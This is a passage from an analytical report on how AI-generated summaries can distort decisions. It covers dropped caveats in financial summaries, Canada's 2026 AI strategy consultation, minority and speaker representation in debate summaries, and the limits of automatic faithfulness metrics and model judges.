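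Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length*, got a much more favourable result with newer models. They asked models to rank the sentences in 120 web documents by importance. At least 12 people had highlighted passages in each document for their own use. GPT-5.4's top fifth of sentences included 38.4% of those that readers had highlighted most, but only 19.9% of other sentences of similar length and position. GPT-5.4 predicted what the crowd would highlight about as well as a single human reader did, and Claude Opus 5 did somewhat better.

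The newer models may be better, but the experiments also differ in the task, ranking sentences versus writing a summary, and in the standard of comparison, ordinary readers' highlights versus experts' ratings. Nakayashiki and Watanabe, who work for a company that makes a highlighting tool, treat the conflict as unresolved. Their result is also weaker for very short summaries. The gap between highlighted and similar sentences fell from about 20 percentage points to 8 when GPT-5.4 could keep only 5% of the document, which is close to the length of the summaries in the investment experiment. And a sentence that many people want to save may not be the one a decision depends on. A reader might highlight the 15% chance of failure at Northgate and skip the date by which the backup data centre has to be working.

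### How the choice of model tilts the decision

Some of the four summarizing models that Lee and colleagues compared tended to make companies look worse than the full text did, and others made them look better, which pushed decisions in different directions. Two models' summaries of the same document led to different decisions in about one case in four, though part of that will be due to the decision models' own inconsistency. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) also found differences between models when they tested older ones on product reviews and news interviews. Most of the models changed the framing, for example from positive to neutral, in about 15% of summaries, but one small model did so in 34.5%.

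If many offices used the same model, they would also share its bias. A second summary from a different model lets the reader compare the two, and merging two models' summaries reduced flips on filings from 31.5% to 25.6%.

Two models can miss the same thing, so agreement between their summaries is weak evidence that neither dropped an important caveat. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters to an LLM?*, compared what seven models kept when summarizing news articles and chat conversations. All seven prioritized names and central events over supporting details. Models from the same family made especially similar choices, and family mattered more than size. Trienes and colleagues found no consistent family resemblance in their data, so it is uncertain how much independence an office gains by using a second model from another company.

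### Two ways to keep the context

Lee and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, which was to improve the request. They told the summarizer to keep the comparisons, caveats and offsetting evidence that affect how a reader would interpret each point. They also explained that another model would make a bearish, neutral or bullish judgement from the summary alone, and asked the summarizer to preserve the direction and confidence of the original. The summary was still limited to 20 bullet points.

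Flips on filings fell from 31.5% to 21.2%, which removes about two-fifths of the excess over rereading. Flips on earnings calls fell only from 24.9% to 22.1%, which could easily be due to chance. The experiment can't separate the effect of asking for caveats from that of describing the decision, but an official can do both in the same request. The result gives some support to defenders of AI summaries, who argue that users can tell a model what the minister has to decide, but about a fifth of decisions still flipped.

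The second remedy adds a check against the source:

1. Two models, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash, each write a summary using the better request.
2. A software agent, which is a language model that can use tools, looks for points on which the summaries differ.
3. It searches the full document for those points and reads short passages around the matches. It has to make at least four such checks.
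4. It picks the summary that overstates the source less. If the two are about equal on that, it picks the one that covers more of the relevant material.

In the Lockheed Martin case, the agent chose the DeepSeek summary using this procedure. The agent has to choose one summary and leave it unchanged, because in early trials its edits tended to disrupt the context that the summaries had preserved.

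The checks brought the flip rate down to 19.5% for filings and 19.9% for calls. These are the lowest averages in the experiment, but the improvement over the better request alone is not statistically significant. The agent starts from disagreements between the two summaries, so the checks do not cover caveats that both omit. Summarizing the filings cost $9.07 with the checks and $6.69 with the plain request, a difference of about one cent per filing. A department could reasonably pay for the checks on a single important document even if the added benefit is uncertain, but for a large batch the better request probably provides most of the improvement.

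### From investment models to ministers and directors

The biggest uncertainty is whether people would change their minds as often as these decision models did. Matera (2025), in *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs*, found that professional analysts overreact to optimism in earnings calls and underreact to discussion of risk. People who discount warnings might be less affected when a summary drops one, but more affected when it makes the good news more prominent. Human investors also know things about a company that the decision models had to ignore, and can open the filing if a summary seems odd.

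A decision flip isn't necessarily a mistake, either. The full text is the managers' account of their own results, so a summary that removed their spin could lead to a better decision. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023) offered related evidence in *Bloated Disclosures*, reporting that ChatGPT's summaries explained the stock market's reactions better than the original disclosures did. They withdrew the paper in October 2025 after one of them could not reproduce key results.

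Lee and colleagues tested their summaries against actual share returns, using a commercial forecasting product. Its forecasts were worse with plain summaries than with the full documents, but improved by 8.3% with summaries chosen after the source checks. This suggests that the flips caused by plain summaries did more harm than good. But the comparison covers only one product over three quarters, gives no margin of error, and reports only relative changes in a measure of how well the forecasts ranked companies. That is too little evidence to establish that a checked summary is better than the full document.

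All the named summarizers were small, inexpensive models, and the strongest models of late 2026 may keep more context. But size alone may not be enough. In tests by Belem and colleagues, the full GPT-5.4 changed the certainty of newspaper rewrites about as often as the smallest model in its family.

The kind of decision also matters, because coarser judgements may be more robust. When Lee and colleagues used five bands of return instead of three, Gemini's flip rate with plain summaries rose from 33.0% to 36.0% for filings and from 23.9% to 30.7% for calls. An official who uses summaries to sort papers by topic is therefore probably taking a smaller risk than one who uses them to choose between options.

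Dropped caveats could be a bigger or smaller problem in policy papers than in filings. Policy papers often include their own summary, which a model can follow. But a minister's decision is often conditional, such as approving Northgate only if the backup data centre is ready by March. If the condition is lost but the answer is still "approve", three labels can't record the change.

Evidence suggests that important omissions also occur outside finance. Elaraby and Litman (2025), in *ARC*, found that eight open models often left out critical arguments when they summarized long legal opinions and scientific articles. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave mostly positive feedback on AI summaries of patients' records. When they reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than invented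 content. One summary also described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the record said "moderate", which could have led to the wrong treatment.

Researchers could adapt the investment experiment to policy fairly easily. Officials would read either a full submission or its summary, choose to approve, reject or defer the proposal, and list any conditions they would attach. Some officials would have to judge the same full submission twice, because people also change their minds on rereading. Without that baseline, researchers couldn't tell how many of the changed decisions were due to the summary.

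## How summaries treat disagreement and minority views

A summary can report the most common opinions accurately and still mislead a minister about how much people disagree. It may leave out one side of an argument, or put two incompatible proposals in the same sentence as if everybody wanted both. In early 2026, critics accused the Canadian government of publishing such a summary, which officials had written with the help of four language models. Much of the evidence is public, but officials edited the models' text, so controlled tests are needed to find out what models do by themselves.

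### Canada's AI strategy consultation

In October 2025, Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, asked the public 26 questions about the country's next AI strategy. More than 11,300 people and organizations sent about 64,600 answers, and 28 experts on a government task force wrote 32 reports. The ministry published a summary of the answers and reports on 2 February 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026).

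ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) describes the method:

1. SimpleSurvey, a Canadian survey tool, analysed the answers for keywords, topics and sentiment.
2. Four models (Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash) cleaned the answers and sorted them into themes and subthemes.
3. Staff reviewed the work at several stages and checked that the sorting was right at least 90% of the time.
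4. Officials drafted the report from the models' output, paraphrasing some of it and copying some directly.

ISED analysed the expert reports in the same way. It also consulted outside researchers, who suggested using those reports to refine the search for "meaningful minority opinions".

The ministry defended the method by saying it allowed "thorough, unbiased reporting in record time", months faster than traditional analysis. The time saving is plausible, since one person would need about 210 working days to read 64,600 answers at the rate implied by the British government's estimate for its own consultations. But a team of ten could have read them all in about a month.

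The 90% check covers the sorting of answers into categories, not the text of the report, so even perfect sorting would not guarantee that the report described each category fairly. A 10% error rate would put about 6,460 answers in the wrong category. If 2% of the answers, or about 1,300, raised a particular objection, the sorting could miss every one of them and still pass.

### What the experts disagreed about

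In *An Illusion of Consensus*, law professor Michael Geist argued that ISED had softened the experts' blunt advice and made the experts appear to agree. Their main complaint, as he read it, was that Canada does excellent research but fails to turn it into products, and some of them blamed slow government decisions. ISED instead presented its policy areas as parallel priorities. Geist considered the difference on regulation the most important. Some experts wanted rules quickly and others warned that broad rules would hold back Canadian companies, but the summary presented public trust as a shared goal.

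Geist uploaded the 32 reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity, so he was comparing one AI-assisted summary with two others. He also asked the chatbots for areas of disagreement. A summary that answers that request will contain more disagreement than one organized by theme, even if both are accurate.

But people who read the reports reached a similar conclusion. A reporter for the technology news site BetaKit read all 348 pages for *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force*. The experts largely agreed that Canada leads in research, lags in commercialization and lacks computing capacity, but their solutions sometimes conflicted. Jaxson Khan, a former adviser at the ministry who also read all 32 reports, wrote in BetaKit's *An insider's take on Canada's AI task force report* that "the diagnosis is often remarkably consistent, but the prescriptions are not."

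The table sets some of the proposals that BetaKit's reporter found beside ISED's summary of the expert reports.

| Issue | One expert | Another expert | ISED's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Daniel Debow: keep the rules "clear and lightweight" | Mary Wells: create an independent AI regulator and set "red lines" | "Widespread support" for ethical safeguards and streamlined regulation |
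| New public bodies | David Naylor: avoid launching new AI agencies | Taylor Owen: create a Digital Safety Commission | Several reports called for oversight mechanisms |
| Data centres | Benjamin Bergen: make them "as-Canadian-as-possible", under full legal control | Garth Gibson: let international cloud companies run some of the national centres | Many reports called for domestically controlled data centres |

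Nothing in the last column is clearly false. On regulation, ISED's sentence includes part of both Debow's and Wells's advice, but a minister who read only that sentence would not learn that there was a choice to make. ISED's summary also obscures a choice about public money. It recommends both grants and government purchasing, but in their reports Sonia Sennik called for "procurement over grants" and James Neufeld warned that grants tie up talent in "zombie" companies.

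BetaKit's reporter picked out the most compelling ideas from each report, so the article can't show how many experts were on each side. It does show that the reports contained the disagreements Geist described, so his chatbots had not invented them.

### How divided the public was

ISED acknowledged public disagreement, writing that stakeholders were "divided between optimism for AI's potential and skepticism about its risks" and that many respondents feared an AI bubble. But it gave no numbers. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* pointed out that respondents had supposedly "strongly emphasized" the need for AI talent, with no indication of how many did.

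For BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, journalists built keyword lists and used a program to search the published answers for them. Words about economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and words about harms in 34.6%. Among the narrower themes, economic growth appeared in 35%, ethical harms in 32%, environmental harms in 27% and productivity in 21%. The minister's office did not tell BetaKit how ISED had weighted the responses.

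These figures are a useful check, but they measure vocabulary better than opinion. Someone who praised Canada's "ethical" research would count towards harms, and someone who doubted that AI would bring growth could count towards benefits. ISED also used some of the words in its own questions, including one about how to keep research "ethically grounded" and another about security risks. The two percentages could come from opposing camps, or from mostly the same people mentioning both benefits and harms. BetaKit called the public divided in its headline, which only the first reading would support.

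BetaKit also suggested that ISED had exaggerated the importance of productivity by discussing it under the second theme. That inference is weak because the themes follow the order of the consultation's eight policy areas, which ISED had set in advance.

The disagreement faded as the text got shorter. In the body of the report, respondents wanted strict regulation of generative AI and penalties for companies that broke the rules. In the conclusion, ISED reported a "general consensus" that trust depends on transparency, accountability and robust governance, supported by certification standards, audits and AI literacy. The legal scholar Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, called this "a rather convenient consensus", since these tools are largely voluntary and the government was probably heading that way already. She slightly overstated the contrast, because the conclusion also mentions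 strict liability laws. The shortest version, on ISED's web page *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, turns the themes into instructions such as "Build sovereign compute and data infrastructure" and doesn't mention that respondents disagreed.

### Models or officials

The public record does not show how much the models shaped this summary and how much officials' editing did. The political scientist Attard-Frost, in *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, noted that ISED had not disclosed its prompts, sorting thresholds or review procedures, or marked which passages the models wrote. Attard-Frost thought the result was a "false consensus", but the same words could have come from a model that merged two opposing proposals or from an official who preferred not to publicize a dispute.

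Some evidence hints at a human cause. BetaKit observed that the findings echoed much of what the AI minister and the prime minister had argued for before the consultation. Governments smoothed over disagreements long before they had language models, and Scassa pointed out that people put their own spin on results all the time. The consultation questions may also have contributed, since most were about how Canada could achieve something rather than whether it should.

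ISED could settle much of this by publishing the models' output from before officials edited it. It deserves credit for publishing the public's answers and all 32 expert reports, because nobody could have checked the summary without them. The strategy was out by early June, when Friesen (2026) wrote about it in *Canada's new AI strategy is ambitious and the hard part starts now*.

### Which speakers disappear from debate summaries

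Nobody edited the summaries tested in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*. Five models, all from 2025 or earlier, summarized 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, which contained 1,242 speeches. The researchers wanted to know whether a reader could tell from the summary what each speaker had said, and measured this in two steps:

1. A separate model, Qwen3, read only the summary and wrote down each speaker's issue, position, argument and proposal.
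2. A program compared that reconstruction with the original speech, using a measure of similarity in meaning called BERTScore. A speaker who was missing from the summary scored 0.

A toy debate in the paper shows why the researchers scored each speaker separately. John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls this a waste of money, and Ringo would rather buy pastries. When the researchers compared whole summaries with the whole debate, a summary that swapped John's and Paul's opinions scored 0.72, while a fair paraphrase scored only 0.62. When they scored each speaker separately, the swapped version scored 0.50 and the paraphrase 0.56. The paraphrase now ranks higher, but the gap is small, so the method is more trustworthy for averages over many speeches than for any single one. Three experts who checked a sample of Qwen3's reconstructions judged 96% of them accurate.

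The researchers also tried summarizing in stages. The model first summarized each speech under fixed headings (positions, issues, arguments and proposals), then combined the summaries under each heading, and finally merged the four results. The table shows the scores that the study's regression coefficients imply for the first, middle and last speakers.

| Model | In one step: first, middle, last | In stages: first, middle, last |
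|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.44, 0.47, 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46, 0.17, 0.22 | 0.38, 0.26, 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35, 0.18, 0.20 | 0.26, 0.21, 0.20 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.14, 0.08, 0.19 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.09, 0.06, 0.11 | 0.10, 0.09, 0.09 |

When they summarized in one step, the two Claude models represented the first speaker far better than the speakers in the middle. The two smallest models left out many of the middle speakers. GPT-5 represented speakers most evenly, which suggests that stronger models may have less of this problem.

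Summarizing in stages made every model's summaries more even, but for the Claude models some of the gain in fairness came from representing early speakers less well. Wan and colleagues found that summarizing piece by piece hurt faithfulness. The results may differ because the staged method divides a debate by speech and type of content, whereas many others cut a document at arbitrary points.

Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers did not significantly affect their bias towards particular positions in the debate. GPT-5 also scored lower overall when given this instruction.

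Speakers of less widely used languages also scored lower, even when the model worked from the official English translations. The models may not be the cause, because the translations may have lost some of the meaning and the similarity measure is less reliable for those languages.

The Claude models' summaries included more of what left-of-centre members said. When Phi-4 worked in stages, its summaries became more even but showed the same tilt. The tilt came from leaving out more of what other members said, not from misreporting them. The analysis controlled for when each member spoke but not for the length or subject of the speech, so political bias is only one possible explanation.

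### Whether the arguments on both sides survive

A minister may not care whether a summary includes every speaker, as long as it includes the main arguments. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026) developed a test for this in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*. A model maps which statements support or attack each proposal, once for the debate and once for the summary. A formula then uses each map to score the strength of every proposal between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means that support and attack balance.

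Suppose, to use the invented Northgate example, that a committee debates whether to approve the new payments system. One member says that it will cut costs. Two others object, one because the backup data centre may be late and one because the failure estimate rests on only two years of records. The proposal starts at 0.5 and each argument has a strength of 0.2. Two arguments on the same side, with strengths a and b, combine as

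a + b − ab,

so the objections together have a strength of 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.04 = 0.36. This exceeds the supporting argument's 0.2 by 0.16. The stronger side then moves the proposal that share of the way towards its own end of the scale:

strength = 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.42.

In a real debate, arguments also attack and support one another, and the formula accounts for those links first. Cunningham and colleagues check whether the summary keeps the proposal's strength on the same side of 0.5, and whether that strength stays within 0.1 of the original.

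| Text | Strength | Same side of 0.5 | Within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full debate | 0.42 | | |
| Summary with only the supporting argument | 0.60 | No | No |
| Summary with one argument from each side | 0.50 | No | Yes |
| Summary with only one objection | 0.40 | Yes | Yes |

The last summary passes both checks although it omits the whole case for approval. The method also measures the share of arguments that favour the proposal, which would reveal the omission because it falls from one third to zero. In the paper's own worked example, the summary that Cunningham and colleagues describe as much more faithful also omits every argument for one proposal.

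Researchers applied the method to two European Parliament debates, each summarized by Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. Sonnet's summaries kept 26% of proposals on the correct side in one debate and 53% in the other, while Haiku's kept 19% and 47%. In the second debate, every proposal's strength in Haiku's summary differed from the original by more than 0.1. A proposal for the EU to continue its programme of better regulation had a strength of 0.47 in the debate, 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Haiku's, which had reduced the opposition to a single sentence. The two models' summaries scored nearly the same on standard faithfulness metrics.

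The low percentages make the summaries look worse than they are. Many proposals had a strength of exactly 0.50 in the debate, so even a move to 0.52 counted as a failure. Haiku also drew the argument maps, and in a separate test it classified the relation between two statements correctly only 68% of the time, although human experts found the task hard too. In the debate maps, statements could only support or attack earlier ones, but in the summary maps, sentences could support each other in a circle, which may have pushed the strengths up. A rise from 0.47 to 0.89 is too large to dismiss, but two debates are not enough to estimate how often models present a contested proposal as popular.

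### When most people agree and a few do not

In a public consultation, thousands of people may hold one view and a few dozen another. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites earlier research showing that summaries of opinions can suppress minority views even when their overall meaning is similar to that of the original opinions.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested AI summaries of public opinion on two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. For each question, 1,000 Americans wrote an opinion and said whether they thought it differed from what most people in the country believed. Models then summarized all 1,000 opinions. A small judge model, trained on people's ratings, scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion.

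Every model represented the self-described minority less well. The gap was up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models in the study's main benchmark differed by 0.07 in overall quality. When the researchers instead used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed almost no gap (0.001 to 0.002), so group size does not explain the result.

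The people who felt outnumbered were mostly not the same people the software identified as having rare arguments. Those who felt outnumbered often wrote that they weren't sure, which is hard for any summary to represent, and their opinions could be quite common. One person the software identified thought that tariffs would restart conversations about race. An official would probably want to hear about a rare argument like that even if the person who made it felt mainstream. The judge model's ratings had a correlation of only about 0.48 with human ratings, but they were still much closer to people's views than those of the general-purpose models tested as judges.

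The order of the opinions made no meaningful difference, unlike in the parliamentary debates. The average quality of the summaries levelled off at about 100 opinions, so a model given thousands of answers at once may get little from most of them. ISED's approach of sorting the answers first is therefore sensible, although a minority view could still disappear when officials or models turn the sorted themes into text.

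A fair summary can give a view held by 3% of respondents less space than one held by 60%, but it should still tell the minister that the view exists and roughly how many people hold it, particularly if the policy would hurt those people. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, found that prompting models to consider how frequent each opinion was made their summaries fairer, especially with larger models. ISED had already sorted its answers by theme and sentiment, so it could have printed a count beside each claim with little extra work. With a sorting error of up to 10%, the counts would have been approximate, but they would have given readers a much better idea of what "many" meant.

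## Whether automatic metrics detect these distortions

Few offices can pay someone to check every AI summary against its source, so a reliable automatic check would be valuable. Researchers have built many automatic checks, called faithfulness metrics. The best ones of 2026 catch most unsupported claims and contradictions in short texts, though some raise many false alarms. Results on long documents are more mixed. Nearly all faithfulness metrics check only what a summary contains, so they can't detect omissions.

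### How each kind of metric works

ROUGE, which dates from 2004, counts how many words or phrases a summary shares with a reference summary that a person has written. In its simplest form,

ROUGE-1 recall = words in the reference that also appear in the summary ÷ words in the reference.

Suppose the reference summary reads "The estimate may be too low". A summary that reads "The estimate may be too high" shares five of the six words, so it scores 0.83 on word overlap. "The true risk could be greater" has the right meaning but shares only "the" and "be", so it scores 0.33. An official with a new report also has no reference summary to compare with.

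Entailment metrics instead compare the summary with the source, using a language model trained to decide whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. SummaC (2022) applies this test to pairs of sentences, one from the source and one from the summary, and combines the results into a single score. AlignScore (2023) works with longer chunks of the source. In July 2026, Williams used an entailment model on summaries of clinical trials, scoring each summary by the share of its sentences with an entailment probability above 0.5. These scores had no meaningful correlation with the annotator's ratings for unsupported claims.

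Question-answering metrics such as QAGS (2020) generate questions from the summary, answer each one once from the summary and once from the source, and compare the answers. If a summary of the invented Northgate paragraph put the chance of failure at 50%, the program might generate the question "What chance of failure does the team give?" The answer would be 50% from the summary and 15% from the source, which would expose the error.

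Trained checkers are models built for one job, deciding whether a passage supports a claim. MiniCheck's developers had few real errors to train it on, so in 2024 they had GPT-4 write faulty examples. The open version of Vectara's detector is tiny by current standards, with 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In *HHEM 2.1*, the announcement of that generation, Vectara claimed that its detector beat GPT-4 at detecting hallucinations. Vectara uses a commercial version for its current leaderboard.

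A model judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the source, the summary and a set of instructions. Many judges first split the summary into separate claims. *HalluScan* (2026) defines the score as

faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims in the summary.

A judge's instructions can affect what it accepts as faithful. The *HalluScan* judge is allowed to use general knowledge as well as the source, so it could accept a true statement that isn't in the source. *AgenticSum* (2026), a system for summarizing medical notes, tells its judge not to use outside knowledge and to score factual consistency and completeness separately, each from 1 to 5.

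Model judges have largely replaced the older methods. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), which promotes an alternative, describes the mainstream design of 2026 as a judge that scores each answer and withholds those with too little support. In a 2026 competition on summarizing doctor-patient conversations, the organizers used a Gemma 4 model to check each claim and score coverage separately, according to *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026).

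### Scoring a summary of a long document

Most of the older metrics can take in only a few pages at once. The usual way round this has four steps:

1. For each sentence in the summary, a program finds the K sentences in the source that are most similar in meaning.
2. It adds w neighbouring sentences on each side, which gives K short passages.
3. The metric scores how well each passage supports the summary sentence, and the program keeps only the highest score.
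4. The program averages these scores over all the sentences in the summary.

If M is the metric, sⱼ is the jth of m summary sentences and dⱼₖ is the kth passage found for it, then

score(sⱼ) = maxₖ M(sⱼ, dⱼₖ) and summary score = (1/m) Σ score(sⱼ).

Suppose the Northgate estimate comes from a long report and its condition appears forty pages later. The summary gives the 15% chance of failure but omits the condition. All passages and scores in this table are invented.

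| Passage in the source | Similarity to the summary sentence | Support score |
|---|---|---|
| Page 12: "The team estimates about a 15% chance that Northgate will fail for more than a day next year." | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Page 30: "A failure of Northgate lasting more than a day would delay payments." | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Page 52: "All estimates assume that a backup data centre is working by March." | 0.38 | 0.02 |

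If K is 2, the program never retrieves page 52. But retrieving it wouldn't change the sentence's score, because the sentence keeps its best score, 0.98 from page 12. Under this rule, an extra passage can raise a sentence's score but never lower it, so a caveat elsewhere in the report can't count against a claim that matches one passage well.

Leaving out the condition can even raise a summary's score. Suppose the three sentences of a careful summary score 0.98, 0.94 and 0.60, for an average of 0.84. The 0.60 belongs to the sentence about the backup data centre, which is harder to match with a single passage. Removing that sentence raises the average to 0.96, so an office that used the metric to pick a summary would pick the one that misleads the minister.

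Averaging hides errors too. If 39 claims in a summary score 1 and one scores 0, the summary gets 0.975, even if the false claim is the one the decision depends on.

A checker that processes the whole document avoids the retrieval problem but still does not score omitted caveats. *Fast and Faithful* (2026) describes such a checker, whose developers built their own test because existing benchmarks did not require reasoning over long texts. The longest document in RAGTruth, a widely used collection of AI answers with errors marked by people, has 2,632 tokens, or about four pages by OpenAI's conversion.

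### Changing the wording but not the meaning

A good metric should give the same score to two summaries that mean the same thing. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, November 2025) tested whether six metrics dating from 2021 to 2024 do this. The six were MiniCheck, AlignScore, two versions of SummaC, BARTScore and UniEval. BARTScore measures the probability a language model assigns to the summary given the source, and UniEval prompts a model with questions about several qualities of the text.

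The study used GPT-4o to edit human-written summaries in seven ways: paraphrasing, simplifying, substituting synonyms, using a narrower vocabulary, shortening, rewriting statements as equivalent negations, and adding an unrelated sentence from the source. It covered 260 summaries of science-fiction stories, 351 of judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and 100 answers to computer science questions, each based on several papers. The sources averaged between 6,000 and 15,000 tokens, or about 10 to 23 pages. That is long for this field but shorter than a typical impact assessment.

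The legal summaries gave the metrics the most trouble. The table shows average scores for the originals and four of the edits.

| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Shortened | Negated | Unrelated source sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
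| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.78 |

Paraphrasing alone lowered the AlignScore score by about a quarter and the SummaC-Conv score by more than a third. These drops are probably false alarms, because a separate entailment check found contradictions in only 0.4% of the paraphrased legal sentences. Adding an irrelevant sentence from the judgment raised five of the six scores, since the judgment fully supports any sentence copied from it. A summary padded with irrelevant sentences could therefore score higher than a better one.

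MiniCheck and UniEval scores changed little under most edits but fell by about half when GPT-4o introduced negations. Mujahid and colleagues attribute this to the metrics' failure to follow logic. I doubt that explains the whole drop, because some of the edits seem to have changed the meaning. The entailment check flagged between 54% and 68% of the negated sentences as contradicting the original summary, compared with about 5% or less for every other edit. The researchers correctly note that the check works one sentence at a time and can misread a harmless negation. But in the example they print, the original says that certain programs learn from observations of fluid dynamics, and the supposedly equivalent version says they do not.

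A metric would be right to give that version a lower score. On the computer science texts, negation lowered AlignScore only from 0.21 to 0.20 and SummaC-Conv only from 0.23 to 0.22. Metrics that look robust because their scores barely changed may therefore have missed real errors. Nobody checked the edits by hand, and one example isn't enough to tell how many went wrong, so the negation results are a poor basis for choosing between metrics. The paraphrasing results are more trustworthy.

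Even the unedited summaries often scored badly. MiniCheck scores averaged 0.56 for the story summaries and 0.32 for the computer science summaries, while AlignScore averaged 0.18 and 0.21. Experts wrote the story summaries, so most of their sentences are presumably faithful, and a low score on a long document is weak evidence of unfaithfulness by itself. Retrieval seems to contribute to the low scores. MiniCheck averaged 0.53 on the legal summaries when it was given only retrieved sentences and their immediate neighbours, compared with 0.84 in the main test, where it apparently had the full judgment.

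Broad statements were also a problem for the metrics. Scores for the judgments and stories tended to fall as a summary sentence resembled more of the source, probably because no single passage supports a general claim. A minister's summary contains many such claims. "The programme's benefits depend on local staffing" might fairly summarise thirty pages and still score poorly.

These experiments mostly measure false alarms. To learn how many errors a detector misses, researchers need summaries in which people have found the errors.

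### Hard cases with human labels

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) built *FaithBench*, a test made up of errors that are hard to detect. They took summaries from Vectara's old leaderboard and kept passages on which five popular detectors often disagreed. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, labeled 660 summaries by ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The annotators separated unwanted errors from questionable cases and from benign additions, which the passage does not support but a reader would accept.

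The main measure is balanced accuracy:

½ × (share of faulty summaries caught + share of faithful summaries cleared).

Guessing would score 50%. The best detector, GPT-4 Turbo used as a judge, reached 58%. The MiniCheck models scored between 51% and 55%, and Vectara's own detectors between 49% and 56%.

These figures exaggerate how badly the detectors perform in ordinary use, because Bao and colleagues chose cases on which detectors disagreed, and several of the detectors they scored were also used to choose the cases. The task itself is also difficult. When the annotators worked independently, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. After discussion, it reached 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only for the clear cases. However, half of the passages had between 106 and 380 words, so the detectors did this badly without the added difficulty of a long document.

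Vectara's researchers and their colleagues then tried to improve on this with FaithJudge, described in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. FaithJudge gives a model judge examples of errors in other summaries of the same article. For each FaithBench summary, the judge received the nine other models' summaries, with the annotators' labels and notes on where the errors were.

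With o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, balanced accuracy rose to 84.0%, from 68.8% for the same model's best result without the examples. The 58% in the original paper isn't comparable, because the FaithJudge evaluation left out the benign and questionable cases, which made the test easier. FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted errors and passed 176 of the 203 faithful ones, so it missed almost one faulty summary in five.

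That is a large improvement for anyone ranking models on a fixed set of articles, but it doesn't help an official with a new impact assessment, because nobody has labeled nine other summaries of it. The official would have to use an ordinary judge or a trained checker. In the same study, GPT-4o averaged 77% as a judge across four collections of summaries, including FaithBench. The larger MiniCheck model averaged 74%, and the open version of Vectara's detector averaged 66%.

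Researchers usually rank detectors by how well they agree with human labels, but those labels may be too lenient. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, point out that one unsupported sentence should make a whole summary unfaithful. If one of a summary's three sentences is unsupported, the strict rule gives the summary its lowest sentence score, 0. An annotator who forms a general impression may give it something closer to the average, 0.67, and call the summary faithful.

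To test this, Zhang and colleagues had five small open models judge every sentence in four benchmarks. On two, the human labels matched a summary's average sentence score better than its lowest sentence score for all five models. On the other two, this was true for only three models. An annotator then reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had rejected in summaries that people had labeled faithful, and confirmed 61 as real errors. A metric can therefore rank first on a benchmark partly because it is as lenient as the annotators, and that leniency is undesirable when checking a risk assessment.

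### Model judges in 2026

The newest judges do better than the detectors of 2024, but they make different kinds of mistakes. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (October 2026), Liu, Xue and colleagues compared GPT-6 Sol with five decision models. A decision model picks one of a few fixed verdicts and gives a probability for each, which makes it much cheaper to run than a model that writes text. One task used 2,675 answers and summaries from RAGTruth, some of which contradicted their source or added information that wasn't in it.

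GPT-6 Sol and two of the decision models, Perplexity Decider and jev, all had a balanced accuracy of about 82.6%, but their errors were very different. GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% of the faulty texts and wrongly flagged 28.8% of the good ones. Perplexity Decider missed 31.5% and wrongly flagged 3.2%, and jev was in between. The table applies those rates to a department with 2,000 summaries, 200 of them faulty.

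| Judge | Faulty summaries caught | Faulty summaries missed | False alarms | Share of flagged summaries that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 188 | 12 | 518 | 27% |
| jev | 159 | 41 | 259 | 38% |
| Perplexity Decider | 137 | 63 | 58 | 70% |

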